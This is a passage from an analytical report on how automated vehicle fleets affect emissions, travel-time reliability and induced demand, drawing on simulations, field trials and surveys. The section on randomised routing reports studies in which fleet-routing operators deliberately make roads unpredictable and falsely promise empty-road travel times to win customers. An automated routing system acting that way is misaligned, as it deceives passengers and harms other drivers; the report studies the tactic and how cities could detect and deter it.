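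Simulations on real street maps show a milder version of the same problem. For *The Traffic Concentration Effects of Urban Navigation Services*, Cornacchia, Pedreschi and colleagues (2024) collected recommended routes in Florence, Milan and Rome from six navigation services, including TomTom's eco-routing, and simulated traffic with 0 to 100% of drivers following them. In light traffic the services usually cut CO2, by 7 to 11% in Milan when everyone followed them. In heavy traffic in Rome, savings peaked at an average of 3.3%, when 20 to 70% of drivers followed the service. With more followers, emissions rose above the level without navigation services for four of the six, by up to 9.1%. The eco-routing service followed much the same pattern as the others, though in Rome its savings kept growing until 70% adoption.

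The researchers asked for routes based on typical traffic, so their simulated apps couldn't react to jams the apps caused. Real apps can react, so they may do better. An older simulation by Ahn and Rakha (2013), summarised in *The Evolution of Eco-routing under Population Growth* (2026), recalculated routes as roads filled up. In it, eco-routing usually cut fuel use across the network, and cut it more as more drivers adopted it.

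A coordinated fleet can account for the congestion it causes. Houshmand and colleagues simulated a fleet that minimises its total fuel use while human drivers keep switching to their fastest routes. In a network like Braess's, small fleets changed nothing, larger ones saved fuel for everybody, and a fleet that made up all the traffic cut fuel use by 19.1%. When the fleet minimised time instead, it cut travel time by a similar 18.9%. Results for the interstate highways of eastern Massachusetts followed the same trend.

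This result does not establish that fast routing is clean in general. Every route in their Braess network is 61 miles long, so a detour adds no distance. The Audi formula also makes driving cleaner as speed rises to about 70 miles per hour, which is why time and fuel fall together. Houshmand and colleagues call the eco-routing results preliminary and extremely sensitive to the energy model.

The weight an operator gives to emissions can also be too small to matter. In *Multi-Objective Eco-Routing for Dynamic Control of Connected & Automated Vehicles*, Djavadian, Farooq and colleagues (2020) simulated CAVs in downtown Toronto whose routes minimise the sum of travel time, waiting at junctions and greenhouse gases. They report potential cuts of 43% in greenhouse gases, 19% in NOx and 40% in travel time. To combine emissions with time, they used a carbon price of $15.77 a tonne and valued time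 at $0.35 a minute. At those prices, a kilogram of CO2 counts as much as 2.7 seconds of delay. The savings must come almost entirely from shorter trips and waits, so the results provide little evidence about cases where the fastest and cleanest routes differ.

How the software measures emissions also matters. Maglaras and colleagues tested a system in which roadside units collect CO2 reports from passing cars and recommend routes. Its original design compared emissions per second, which makes a queue look clean because a car waiting at a red light emits little each second. After they switched to emissions per metre, the system still cut total CO2 by only 3.3% in heavy traffic and made no clear difference in light traffic. It moved 92 of the 150 cars off the direct road but also rerouted 29 of the 63 cars that were already on the cleaner bypass, and emissions for that group rose by 10%.

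The best field evidence comes from Google. *The power of collaboration* (Arora and Kreidieh, 2026) describes a six-month experiment in ten large American cities. In each city the team picked about 100 congested stretches of road, and on alternate days Google Maps steered trips away from them onto routes with similar travel times. Fewer than 2% of trips changed. Speeds on the chosen stretches rose by about 2% and fuel consumption rates fell by 0.5 to 1.0%, while speeds on all the affected roads rose by about 0.35%. Switching the whole city back and forth is a strong design because it captures the effect on drivers who don't use the app. But Arora and Kreidieh don't report how much farther the diverted cars drove, so outsiders can't check their estimate that the rerouting would save thousands of tonnes of CO2 per city per year.

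### Smoother driving

Automated cars can also save fuel without changing route, by driving so that the cars behind them don't have to brake. In *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles* (2017), researchers tested 22 cars on a ring track. Waves of braking formed on their own, and controlling a single car was enough to dampen them. Taiebat and colleagues cite fuel savings of up to 40% for all the cars together, while Ji and colleagues list a 15% reduction in CO2 under a standard emissions model. Neither figure transfers directly to a motorway. Ji and colleagues note that the track had roughly ten times as many waves per mile as real traffic, and that the cars stayed below 30 miles per hour.

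The largest test on a public road took place in November 2022, also on Interstate 24. The CIRCLES Consortium, a university-led group, ran up to 100 Nissan Rogues in morning rush-hour traffic near Nashville. People steered while software adjusted the cruise control's speed and following distance to open a gap ahead of the car and absorb the next wave. Cameras along 4.2 miles of road tracked the surrounding traffic.

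The researchers judged the effect by comparing drivers just behind a controlled car with drivers farther back. Those close behind used less fuel per second, and their speed varied less. But they also drove more slowly, and a slow car burns less per second even when it burns more per kilometre, the same problem as in the roadside system. The result is encouraging but doesn't settle how much fuel the experiment saved. Ji and colleagues list a cut of 12 to 16% for a field test of this kind of software, and *Traffic Smoothing Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports savings of over 15% in simulations of large waves.

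Ji and colleagues calculate that an extra gap of only 32 metres would cut CO2 by 6 to 11%. But smoothing achieves little in the worst jams. On a day when a crash closed several lanes, the possible saving fell to 2.5%.

All of this evidence comes from tracks and highways, which is its main limit for cities. Traffic lights and crossings cause most stops on city streets, and leaving a larger gap to the car ahead doesn't remove those stops. An operator that claims a smoothing benefit should show it on the kind of road its fleet uses and report it separately from the effect of routing.

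### Electric fleets and their computers

An electric fleet such as Waymo's removes the exhaust of the petrol cars it replaces, but most of the cars it delays still run on petrol. According to figures cited by Maglaras and colleagues, electric cars made up about a quarter of new car sales worldwide in 2025 but only about 5% of cars on the road.

Both effects appear when 100 selfish electric cars replace petrol cars at the river crossing. The petrol cars emitted about 124 kg of CO2. On the first day, the other 900 drivers lose 375 minutes in total, which adds about 19 kg. The fleet's routing therefore cancels about 15% of the exhaust saving, not counting emissions from generating the cars' electricity or the distance they drive empty.

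Electric cars still use more energy in congestion. In *E-CoDrive* (2026), a simulation of an autonomous electric car, the car used the least energy on an empty road. Its energy use usually rose with traffic, although on two of the three maps it was slightly lower in high traffic than in medium traffic.

Taiebat and colleagues point out that the sensors, computers and data links in self-driving cars all draw power. The energy they use depends on time rather than distance, so it adds to b in the formula and not to a. At 20 km/h, the electric car in the table uses about 0.16 kWh per kilometre, and every extra kilowatt of equipment raises that by 0.05 kWh, or almost a third. A car that waits for an hour with 1 kW of equipment running uses as much energy as it would to drive 10 km at a steady pace.

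*Energy-Aware Lane Planning for Connected Electric Vehicles in Urban Traffic* (2025) reports an experiment with a real electric car in simulated traffic. Two ways of choosing lanes used nearly the same energy to move the car, but the slower one used more in total because the auxiliary systems ran for longer.

Computers that draw more power therefore strengthen the case for fast routes. On the river crossing, the equipment would have to draw about 3.7 kW for the time optimum to use less energy than the equilibrium. At 2 kW, saving an hour in traffic would offset about 31 km of driving, well short of the 48 km needed. An assessor should ask the operator for the average power draw, both moving and parked, because it can change which routing uses less energy when detours are smaller.

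### Tyres and brakes

Tyres and brake pads shed fine particles as they wear, so even an all-electric fleet pollutes the streets it drives on. Electric cars brake partly with the motor, which reduces wear on the pads, but they tend to weigh more than similar petrol cars, which wears the tyres faster.

The routing studies above measure fuel, energy or exhaust gases, but not these particles. Distance is a reasonable stand-in for tyre wear, and by that measure the time optimum on the river crossing causes about 21% more tyre wear than the equilibrium, even if every car is electric. Empty driving also wears tyres, so a robotaxi that drives 41% of its distance empty sheds about 1.7 times as much tyre dust per passenger-kilometre as a private car of the same weight. Brake wear depends more on the number of stops, so a longer route without traffic lights could cut brake dust but add tyre dust.

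### Less in total, more on one street

CO2 does the same harm wherever a car emits it, but NOx and particles mostly harm people nearby. Total emissions of these pollutants can fall even when emissions rise on particular streets.

By the Audi formula, fuel use on the river crossing is 2.7% lower at the optimum than at the equilibrium. It falls by 37% on route A and rises by 79% on route B. Vehicles still burn more fuel per kilometre of road on A (98 kg) than on B (40 kg), so the optimum shifts some emissions from the dirtier route to the cleaner one.

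In the Italian simulations, by contrast, traffic concentrated on fewer roads. Large roads such as highways and main arteries make up about 6% of the network, but in Milan their share of CO2 rose from 10% to 26% as adoption of navigation apps rose from zero to 100%. Total emissions in heavy traffic fell by 19 to 22% with the Google and TomTom services. If both sets of figures describe the same service, emissions more than doubled on the large roads and fell by about a third on all other streets. This shift could improve public health if few people live beside the large roads, but harm it if many do.

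In Google's experiment, traffic in Atlanta shifted from the central highway to many smaller flows on roads around the edge of the region. Arora and Kreidieh report that these roads kept higher speeds and lower emissions even with more vehicles. But fuel rates improved by at most about 1%, so total exhaust probably rose on any street where traffic grew by more than that.

A simulator such as SUMO calculates emissions for each car, so an operator that has already simulated a citywide total can also break it down by street with little extra work. The breakdown should cover NOx and particles as well as CO2, by hour of the day, and show the traffic before the fleet arrived for comparison.

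## Checking whether travel times become less predictable

A fleet can leave the average travel time unchanged and still make it harder to arrive on time, if travel times vary more from day to day. Planners call this travel time variability. Suppose a trip takes 16 minutes every day. If it instead took 10 minutes on half of all days and 22 on the rest, the mean would still be 16 minutes, but someone who must never be late would have to allow 22 every day.

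Average travel times can hide much of the loss of predictability on real roads. In 2000 Minnesota turned off the ramp meters (traffic lights that control how fast cars enter a motorway) around Minneapolis and St Paul. Average travel times became 22% worse and reliability 91% worse, according to *Travel Time Reliability*, a guide from the US Federal Highway Administration (FHWA). FHWA's *Analyzing Travel Time Reliability* (2023) cites studies estimating that variability costs travellers about as much as average travel time does.

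For automated fleets there is no comparable field evidence. What follows about them comes from theory and simulation.

### Which measure to report

The standard deviation is the square root of the average squared difference between each day's travel time and the mean. It is 6 minutes for the trip that takes 10 or 22 minutes. The 95th percentile is the time within which the traveller completes the trip on at least 95% of days, which is 22 minutes here. A commuter who allows that much time is late on at most about one working day a month, and never in this example. Buffer time is the 95th percentile minus the mean, which is also 6 minutes here.

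FHWA recommends against using the standard deviation in public reports, because few people understand it and it treats early and late arrivals alike. FHWA prefers percentiles and the buffer index, which is buffer time as a percentage of the mean travel time. But buffer time can mislead when a trip has two typical durations. The table shows what happens as the 22-minute days become more common.

| Share of days at 22 minutes | Mean (min) | Standard deviation (min) | 95th percentile (min) | Buffer time (min) | 80th ÷ 50th percentile |
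|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11.2 | 3.6 | 22 | 10.8 | 1.0 |
| 40% | 14.8 | 5.9 | 22 | 7.2 | 2.2 |
| 60% | 17.2 | 5.9 | 22 | 4.8 | 1.0 |

Buffer time falls as the road gets worse, because the mean rises towards the 95th percentile. The last column shows the measure that US agencies must report to the federal government. According to *reliability 101* (2024), a guide from Florida's transport department (FDOT), a road counts as reliable if this ratio is below 1.5. By that test, the trip is reliable if it takes 22 minutes on 10% or 60% of days, but unreliable if it takes that long on 40% of days.

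An assessor should therefore report the mean and the 95th percentile together, in minutes, with a chart showing how many days had each travel time. The chart is needed because the 95th percentile is 22 minutes in all three rows, so it can't distinguish them. Engineers can keep the standard deviation for statistical tests.

The National Academies, which advise the US government, say that a year of data on the same trip at the same time of day generally captures nearly all the variability that disruptions cause. The data source should stay the same throughout, because FHWA found that GPS records of individual cars show more variability than five-minute averages, and that roadside detectors nearly always show less. A city that switched from detectors to GPS in the year a fleet arrived could mistake the effect of the switch for an effect of the fleet.

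### Randomising routes to win customers

An operator that wants more customers may have a reason to make the roads unpredictable. In their market-share study, Jamróz and colleagues imagine a future in which every car can drive itself. Each day, drivers either drive themselves or switch on the automation and let a central operator choose the route. Drivers compare the travel times of the two options, but they differ in how they value time in a self-driving car. A minute of automated driving may feel like 0.7 minutes of driving to someone who likes to read on the way, and like 1.3 minutes to someone who dislikes giving up the wheel.

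The simplest scenario has two identical roads. Each takes 10 minutes when empty, and its travel time rises linearly to 20 minutes if everybody uses it. (The original uses abstract units, which are multiplied by ten here to give minutes.) Nine in ten drivers are keen, with a value of 0.7, and the rest are reluctant, with a value of 1.3.

If the operator splits traffic evenly every day, both roads take 15 minutes. Keen drivers join because 15 minutes in the fleet feel like 10.5 to them, but reluctant drivers stay out because the same trip feels like 19.5. The operator can't persuade reluctant drivers to join by always assigning them a quicker road, because they could drive on that road themselves.

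Every morning, the operator tosses a coin to decide which road gets 90% of the cars and which gets 10%. The crowded road takes 19 minutes and the quiet one 11. Reluctant passengers always get the quiet road and keen ones the crowded road. Anyone driving alone has to guess which road is quiet, so their expected travel time is 15 minutes.

| | Actual time in the fleet (min) | How long it feels (min) | Expected time driving alone (min) |
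|---|---|---|---|
| Keen passengers (90%) | 19 | 13.3 | 15 |
| Reluctant passengers (10%) | 11 | 14.3 | 15 |

Everyone now prefers the fleet, so the operator has the whole market. But the average trip takes 18.2 minutes, 21% longer than with an even split. The keen passengers are worse off too, since their trip would have felt like 10.5 minutes if the operator had never started tossing coins. They stay because no single passenger can bring back the even split by leaving.

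Jamróz and colleagues also describe how an operator could get every driver to join. It starts by copying the routes human drivers would have chosen, which is enough to attract the 90% who are keen to join. Then, each day, it picks one of the two roads at random and sends all of its cars that way. The remaining drivers split evenly between the roads and find that each takes 10.5 minutes on half of all days and 19.5 on the other half. The operator then offers them a trip of no more than 11 minutes, and they join.

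During the middle stage, the remaining human drivers still average 15 minutes, exactly as they did before the fleet arrived. A city that compared only averages would find that the fleet had done them no harm. (On roads where delay rises more and more steeply with traffic, their average would get longer as well.)

People who expect such swings will also change when they leave home. In the study's appendix, a minute of lateness is counted as twice as bad as a minute of earliness. If a trip is equally likely to take 11 or 19 minutes, it is then best to always allow 19 and arrive eight minutes early half the time. If fewer than a third of days were slow, it would be better to allow 11 minutes and sometimes be late. By the same reasoning, planning for the 95th percentile of travel time suits people for whom a late minute is 19 times as bad as an early one.

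Fleet passengers avoid this problem because the operator knows which road will be crowded and can pick them up at the right moment. The operator therefore gives up less by randomising. Once the penalty for arriving early is included, a 70/30 split is enough to keep the reluctant passengers, and the average trip is only about 5% longer than with an even split.

The scenario depends on strong assumptions. Drivers can join or leave the fleet every day at no cost, everyone travels between the same two points, automated driving always comes with the operator's routing, and the operator knows how each person feels about automation. Most importantly, people outside the fleet can't find out which road is crowded before setting out. If an app told them, they could drive alone on the quiet road in about 11 minutes. That is shorter than the fleet trip feels to either group, so passengers would start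 to leave the fleet. Live traffic maps already provide some of this information, though early in the rush hour a road that is about to fill up may still look clear.

### When operators compete

*Randomized routing strategies of fleets of CAVs may prove market efficient* (Jamróz, Gorczyca and Kucharski, 2026) tests whether competition penalizes an operator that makes trips longer. It simulates 200 drivers for 300 days on two identical roads. Each road takes 5 minutes when empty and 10 when half of the drivers use it. Drivers' attitudes vary around an average of 0.7, and drivers lose trust in an operator whose trips take longer than it promised.

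The simulated operators used one of three methods. The simplest splits the fleet evenly between the roads. The second picks a road at random to be the quiet one and sends the passengers who like automation least along it. The third also picks the quiet road at random, but sends each passenger along it only as often as needed to keep that person using the service.

With a single operator, the third method won the most customers and the even split the fewest. With the attitudes in the simulation, about 88% of drivers would choose the fleet if travel times were equal, so the operator makes everyone's travel times longer and less stable to attract only some of the remaining 12%. Randomising operators also gained a lasting advantage by falsely promising the travel time of an empty road, half of what was achievable. An operator that used an even split and promised too much soon lost its advantage.

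When two operators competed, one that randomised did slightly better than one that split its cars evenly, so the second had to change its method to stay competitive. When both randomised, neither had a clear advantage, and travel times varied a great deal. Competition can therefore spread randomising instead of ending it. Randomising also beat the even split in a more detailed SUMO simulation with 150 cars and a stop sign on each road.

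But the operators in this model have unusual incentives. The city pays them out of traffic taxes in proportion to their number of users, so longer trips reduce their income only if passengers leave. Jamróz and colleagues found that a city could make randomising no longer worthwhile by basing the payment about equally on market share and on a short average travel time for all drivers. The operators still competed under this scheme.

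### Cars that are still learning

Travel times can also become erratic without any operator intending it, while the routing software is learning. Psarou, Akman and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicles Using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Routing Decisions*, simulated 22 drivers choosing between two routes to the same place. The shorter route has to give way at a junction, and the longer one has priority. The average trip lasts 53 seconds if everybody takes the shorter route and 66 seconds if everybody takes the longer one. Both patterns are user equilibria, meaning that no driver gains by switching alone.

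The human drivers learn for 200 days and settle on the short route. Then some of them become automated cars that learn by trial and reward. When only one car learns, it quickly finds the short route with every algorithm tested. When ten learn at once, five of the seven algorithms (IQL, ISAC, MASAC, QMIX and VDN) still haven't found it after about 8,000 simulated days, or 22 years, and their cars still choose almost at random. The other two, IPPO and MAPPO, need about 6,000 days. Some algorithms have trouble with as few as four learning cars.

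The cars get stuck because each one's best choice depends on which routes the others try that day. A car on the short route has to give way to any car on the long one, so the short route looks worse than it is while some cars are trying the long one.

Human drivers lose time as a result. At the end of the experiment, their trips averaged 66 to 72 seconds with the five algorithms that failed. Over the whole experiment, each human driver lost about 33 to 36 hours with those algorithms and about 12 hours with the two that succeeded. These losses amount to between 5 and 16 seconds a day on a trip that used to take less than a minute.

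In another version, human drivers could switch routes while the cars were learning. IPPO and MAPPO still converged, but on the long route, and human drivers' trips ended up taking 74 to 78 seconds. A disturbance during training can thus have lasting harmful effects, because once most drivers have moved to the worse route, no one gains by switching back alone.

The experiment is weaker evidence about day-to-day predictability than it may seem. Psarou and colleagues report that the standard deviation of human drivers' travel times rose from 13 seconds to between 24 and 27 seconds with the algorithms that failed. But the 13 seconds comes from the settled system, where the simulator gives each driver exactly the same time every day, so it must reflect differences between drivers. Part of the increase may too, and the published figures don't separate those differences from day-to-day variation.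 A city should ask how much each driver's own travel time varies from day to day.

Results from 22 drivers also can't simply be scaled up, because independent choices tend to cancel out in larger groups. On the river crossing, if 100 fleet cars each chose a route by tossing their own coin, the number on route A would typically vary by about five cars, which changes the trip by about eight seconds. If the operator tossed one coin for all 100, route A would take 11.8 minutes on some days and 14.4 on others. So travel times become less predictable mainly when cars change route together. Some learning algorithms may also cause cars to do this. In the URB benchmark, Akman and colleagues saw sudden jumps in travel time with QMIX, and suggest that all the cars were revising their expectations at once.

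### Training on streets or in a simulator

Psarou and colleagues argue that existing simulators aren't good enough for training the cars, even though mistakes made in a simulator delay nobody. Real traffic includes accidents, and real people change their departure times, stay at home and choose routes partly at random. A real network can also have up to 10⁴⁰ feasible routes for a trip, while the experiment has two. Cars trained in an inaccurate simulator may therefore have to finish learning on city streets, where each trial takes a day of real traffic and human drivers change their own routes in response. Controlling all the cars with one central program sometimes sped up learning slightly, but the operator would need to know every passenger's destination.

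This is a good argument against releasing half-trained cars, but a weaker one against training them in simulation first, because a simulator that gets many details wrong can still rule out algorithms that fail even on two roads. The experiment also suggests a safer way to finish the training. A single learning car soon copied the human drivers around it and barely affected them, so an operator could start with the routes people already use and try out changes on a few cars at a time.

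More training alone may not help. Akman and colleagues trained QMIX for 20,000 simulated days, more than 54 years, with little improvement. In *Autonomous vehicles need social awareness to find optima in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Psarou, Gorczyca and colleagues (2025) got better results on a similar pair of routes by including each car's marginal cost, the delay it causes others, in its reward. The cars then came close to the best pattern within 100 to 400 days. Calculating that cost means rerunning the day without the car, so this kind of training needs a simulator. The researchers also chose a network where the best route for each car is the best for everyone, which they acknowledge is rare.

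### How likely is either in practice?

An operator has good reason to avoid badly trained cars, because its own passengers have slow trips too. With the five algorithms that failed, the automated cars took 68 to 72 seconds, about as long as the human drivers. An operator can also avoid the problem by using a simple central rule, which beat every learning algorithm in the URB benchmark. Operators don't publish how they train their routing software, so a regulator would have to ask whether any of it learns by trial on public roads. But a company seems unlikely to accept years of slow trips to learn routes that a simple rule could have provided.

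An operator needs a large enough fleet to randomise on purpose. On the two straight-line roads, an operator that sends all its cars one way attracts a reluctant driver (1.3) only if it controls at least about 70% of the traffic, or about 40% if drivers also mind arriving early. These shares fall to about 25% and 13% on the steeper roads of the 2026 simulation, because those roads clog more easily. Every robotaxi service today has far less than 13%.

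Today's robotaxi companies also have a financial reason not to do this. They earn fares and pay for their cars, so trips that take 21% longer mean fewer rides per car. The market-share model fits privately owned cars better, because customers supply the vehicle and the operator sells only the routing. A city should therefore worry less about robotaxis than about one routing service eventually controlling many privately owned automated cars. Having two such services might not make travel times much more predictable. If they were the same size and each tossed its own coin, their choices would cancel out on only about half of all days.

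An operator would find it hard to hide such a scheme from a city that counts cars. Jamróz and Kucharski (2025), in *Detection of coordinated fleet vehicles in route choice urban games*, work out how to identify a fleet's flows on each road from measurements of total traffic. A simpler check needs only daily travel times on two parallel roads. Bad weather slows both roads, and a crash on one tends to push traffic onto the other, slowing it too. But a randomising fleet makes one road slow on the days when the other is quick. Human drivers who all avoid yesterday's slow road can produce a similar pattern, so the city needs to know how often the pattern occurred before the fleet arrived.

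## Adding the trips that easier travel creates

The calculations so far keep the number of trips fixed, but people travel more when travel gets cheaper, faster or less tiring. Transport planners call this extra travel induced demand. The evidence on it comes from calculation, traffic records, surveys and two small experiments with hired drivers. None of it comes from operating a coordinated fleet, so it shows only how people respond to easier travel in general.

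### Generalised cost and elasticity

People deciding whether to drive weigh time as well as fuel, so planners use a generalised cost, which is the money a trip costs plus the value of the time it takes. For example, if a driver values an hour behind the wheel at $9 and averages 30 km/h, the time spent on each kilometre is worth $0.30. Adding $0.25 for fuel and other running costs gives a generalised cost of $0.55 per km.

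An elasticity measures how strongly people respond when this cost changes. If the elasticity is −0.6, a 1% fall in cost brings 0.6% more travel. There are two common ways to apply it to larger changes:

- Linear: percentage change in travel = elasticity × percentage change in cost
- Constant elasticity: new travel ÷ old travel = (new cost ÷ old cost)^elasticity

If a self-driving car halves the cost of time to 0.15 per km, because its owner can read or sleep on the way, the total cost falls from 0.55 to 0.40 per km, or 27%. The linear formula then gives 16% more travel and the constant-elasticity formula gives 21%. The formulas give similar results for small changes in cost, but the gap widens as the change grows, so an assessor should ask which one a forecaster used.

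Better routing has a far smaller effect. Psarou and colleagues found that the average trip in Ingolstadt became 0.5% quicker when 40% of vehicles belonged to a fleet that chose routes selfishly. That lowers the cost of time from 0.30 to 0.2985 per km and the total cost by less than 0.3%, so people travel about 0.16% more by either formula.

A routing scheme can discourage trips even if it saves a lot of time. Moving from the user equilibrium to the system optimum on the river crossing saves the average driver 1.6 minutes, worth about $0.24 at $9 an hour, but it also makes the average trip 1.26 km longer, which adds $0.32 in running costs. Drivers who take fuel into account would therefore find the crossing slightly more expensive. They would find it cheaper if running costs were below about $0.19 per km, as they might be for an electric car charged at home.

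### When the extra trips slow the road

The new trips slow the road down, and the delay discourages some people from travelling. Both formulas leave this out because they treat the road's speed as fixed.

Suppose all 1,000 drivers on the river crossing are at the user equilibrium and then get cars that halve the cost of their time. The constant-elasticity formula predicts 1,210 crossings. The extra traffic would lengthen the trip, so the number settles at about 1,180, and each trip takes 18.2 minutes instead of 16.4. The drivers still prefer this, because they would rather read for 18 minutes than drive for 16.

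The extra trips also delay human drivers, who can't read on the way. If only 100 of the 1,000 people own such cars, those owners make about 21 extra crossings in the same period, and everybody's trip becomes about 11 seconds longer. That is close to the 14 seconds that human drivers lose on this crossing to a selfish fleet of the same size once everyone has adjusted. A city could therefore persuade an operator to route its cars considerately and still see traffic get slower because people travel more.

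The best evidence on how fully new traffic fills a road comes from highway building. *The Fundamental Law of Road Congestion* (Duranton and Turner, 2011) uses records for 228 American metropolitan areas from 1983, 1993 and 2003. A simple comparison of cities can mislead, since governments may build roads where they expect traffic to grow, or in declining places that need the jobs. Duranton and Turner therefore predicted each area's highways from three old maps of a 1947 plan for the interstate network, the railways of 1898 and the routes of expeditions between 1835 and 1850. These maps help explain where highways run today, but their makers could hardly have foreseen traffic in 2003.

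The elasticity of interstate traffic to lane kilometres came out at 1.03. In other words, 10% more interstate brings about 10% more driving on it, and the congestion returns. Duranton and Turner also estimated where the extra traffic comes from:

- Trucks and other commercial driving account for 19 to 29%.
- More driving by existing residents accounts for 9 to 39%.
- People moving to the area account for 5 to 21%.
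- Traffic diverted from other roads accounts for 0 to 10%.

This result is most relevant to claims that connected cars will add capacity by following one another closely. Under the capacity formula that Mehr and Horowitz use, a 10% share of autonomous vehicles could raise a road's capacity by 7%. If drivers respond to that as they respond to new lanes, about 7% more traffic will eventually use the road. This is an extrapolation, because Duranton and Turner studied lanes and not following distances, but drivers have no reason to respond differently to freely flowing traffic depending on its cause.

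Their elasticity of about one measures the response to lane kilometres, while the −0.6 in the worked example measures the response to the cost per kilometre. The two still seem hard to reconcile, because Duranton and Turner note that their law implies an almost flat demand curve, on which a small fall in cost brings a very large rise in travel. Much of the difference probably comes from which drivers and trips each estimate counts. Duranton and Turner estimate that 10% more interstate makes each household drive only about 1% more across all roads. Trucks and new residents account for much of the rest, and those responses can take a decade or more. An elasticity estimated from household surveys leaves most of them out.

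### Households with a chauffeur

Nobody has been able to observe thousands of families with their own driverless cars, so researchers in California approximated this by giving families a chauffeur to drive their own car.

*Projecting travelers into a world of self driving vehicles* describes a pilot that gave 13 subjects in the San Francisco Bay Area 60 hours of free chauffeur service in one week. Their mileage rose by a central estimate of 83%, with a range from 4% to 341%.

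*Simulating Life with Personally-Owned Autonomous Vehicles through a Naturalistic Experiment* (Harb, Malik and colleagues, 2022) describes a larger version, run with 43 households around Sacramento between August 2019 and March 2020. Thirty-four households had a chauffeur for one week and nine for two, again for 60 hours a week. The chauffeur could also drive alone, to collect someone or run an errand. The researchers tracked the cars by GPS and the adults by a phone app, and compared the chauffeur weeks with the week before and the week after. Households still paid for fuel, tolls and parking.

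| | All trips | Without trips the chauffeur drove alone |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle distance | +60% | +33% |
| Number of trips, all modes | +25% | +3% |
| Vehicle trips longer than 20 miles | +75% | +50% |

People made hardly any more trips, but they went farther and used the car where they had previously taken a train, a bicycle or an Uber. Transit trips fell by about 70%, ride-hailing trips by more than half and cycling trips by more than a third. Walking fell by about a tenth, which could be chance. Some commuters who used to take transit into downtown Sacramento had the chauffeur drop them off and take the car home to avoid paying for parking, so one commute produced four car journeys a day, two of them without a passenger.

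The increase varied widely between households. Retired people's mileage rose by 121%, while families with children drove only 18% more, and 10% less if the chauffeur's solo trips are left out. Households that were already driving more than 243 miles a week added only 27%, probably because their days were full. One household with an elderly member and a member who couldn't drive raised its mileage by 700%, and the car halved the non-driver's one-hour commute. Much of the added travel was worth a lot to the people who made it, so it shouldn't be counted only as a traffic problem.

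There are good reasons to distrust the 60% increase. The sample is small, 88% of the participants had a degree, and two-thirds said they couldn't wait for autonomous vehicles to arrive. A third said they had moved some activities into the chauffeur week. Six of the nine households that had a chauffeur for two weeks drove less in the second week. Leaving out trips that began or ended outside the region reduces the increase to 44%.

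Other problems have the opposite effect. Seven in ten participants thought they would have used a real driverless car more, and some avoided trips because they didn't want to trouble the chauffeur. The experiment also excluded households without a car. Its 43 households were too few to slow traffic in Sacramento, so participants didn't experience the congestion that a whole city of such cars would cause.

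In the worked example, the elasticity would have to be about −0.9 for a halving of time cost to produce the 33% increase in travel with people in the car. Producing the full 60% increase would take an elasticity of about −1.5, but that would misuse the formula, because a car's empty trips home don't depend on the value of anyone's time.

### Drivers who already have some automation

Many people own cars with adaptive cruise control and lane-keeping, which take over part of the work of driving. *Partially Automated Vehicles Are Increasing Vehicle Miles Traveled* (Hardman, Chakraborty and Kohn, 2021) reports a survey of such owners in California. Tesla owners with Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, drove 4,888 miles a year more than comparable Tesla owners without it. Among Autopilot users, 36% said that automation had led them to make more long trips, compared with 21% of people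 with other makers' systems. 40% of Autopilot users also said they would try to avoid congestion if they couldn't use the system. If automation makes congestion more tolerable, congestion will discourage fewer trips.

A University of Texas survey of about 1,000 people in Austin gives smaller numbers. *Partially automated vehicles increase VMT* (McCahill, 2022) reports that features such as reversing cameras and adaptive cruise control added about 1,200 miles a year, or 10%, and 2,300 miles, or 19%, when combined with automatic braking.

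Both are comparisons between owners, which is a weakness. As Axios' *How partially automated vehicles could lead to more driving* (2018) points out, people who drive a lot may be more likely to choose these cars, or may grow comfortable with the automation because they drive a lot. The Texas researchers tried to correct for this and found that people attracted to automated features already tended to drive less, so in their sample the bias hid part of the effect. But a reversing camera seems unlikely to make anybody drive hundreds of miles more, and the 10% may still include differences between buyers that the survey missed. The Tesla figure is about 40% of the 12,000 miles that the Austin numbers imply for an ordinary year, which seems too high to be entirely due to a system that still requires the driver to watch the road.

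### Why forecasts differ so much

Taiebat, Stolper and Xu (2019), in *Forecasting the Impact of Connected and Automated Vehicles on Energy Use*, used data on 114,923 households from the 2017 US travel survey to estimate how travel responds to fuel and time costs. They calculated each household's fuel cost from its cars and its time cost from its income, valuing an hour of work travel at the full wage and an hour of other travel at half. Travel responded less to fuel costs (an elasticity of −0.10) than to time costs (−0.40), and the elasticity for the two combined was −0.39. Earlier forecasters of automated travel had used elasticities of −1.0 to −2.3, taken from studies of generalised cost.

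The table applies these values to the worked example, using the constant-elasticity formula.

| Elasticity | Extra travel if time costs half as much | Extra travel if trips are 0.5% quicker |
|---|---|---|
| −0.39, on total cost | 13% | 0.1% |
| −0.6, on total cost | 21% | 0.2% |
| −1.0, on total cost | 38% | 0.3% |
| −2.3, on total cost | 108% | 0.6% |
| −0.40, on time cost alone | 32% | 0.2% |

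Better routing adds little travel even at the highest elasticity, but halving the cost of time could raise travel by as little as an eighth or more than double it. The estimates in the rows for −0.39 and −0.40 differ by a factor of more than two, even though they come from the same households. Part of the reason is that Taiebat and colleagues count only fuel as a money cost, so time is a much larger share of the total cost in their data than in the worked example.

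They prefer to treat fuel and time separately. For cars that use fuel 5 to 20% more efficiently and cut the cost of travel time by up to 60%, they forecast that the average household would travel 2 to 47% more. The increase is larger for the richest households (3 to 58%) than for the poorest (1 to 35%) because richer people respond more to savings in time.

This extra travel can cancel the savings from better fuel economy. Economists call this a rebound effect, or backfire if energy use ends up higher than before. Taiebat and colleagues calculate that the savings from a 20% gain in fuel economy are lost if the cost of time falls by 38%, though their published elasticities and formula give a figure nearer 34%. For all American households together, a 15% gain in fuel economy would save 10.6 billion gallons of petrol a year if nobody drove more. With induced travel, petrol use could instead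 rise by as much as 15.3 billion gallons a year, or 17% of current use.

The forecast has some acknowledged gaps. It compares different households in one year instead of following the same households as their costs change. It leaves out congestion, which would limit some of the growth. It also covers only people who already drive, and omits trips by empty cars and the price of buying an autonomous car.

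Taiebat and colleagues list the results of other researchers beside their own:

| Basis of the estimate | Change in vehicle distance |
|---|---|
| Travel model of the Seattle region, varying the value of time, road capacity and parking costs | −30% to +20% |
| Scenarios built on assumed induced demand | +10% to +20% |
| New trips by older people, the young and people with medical conditions | at most +14% |
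| Elasticities from earlier literature | +4% to +60% |
| Assumed multipliers for easier and cheaper travel | +20% to +160% |
| Private cars in Atlanta driving empty between members of a household | +30% for each car given up |
| Pilot experiment with chauffeurs | +4% to +341% |
| Taiebat and colleagues | +2% to +47% |

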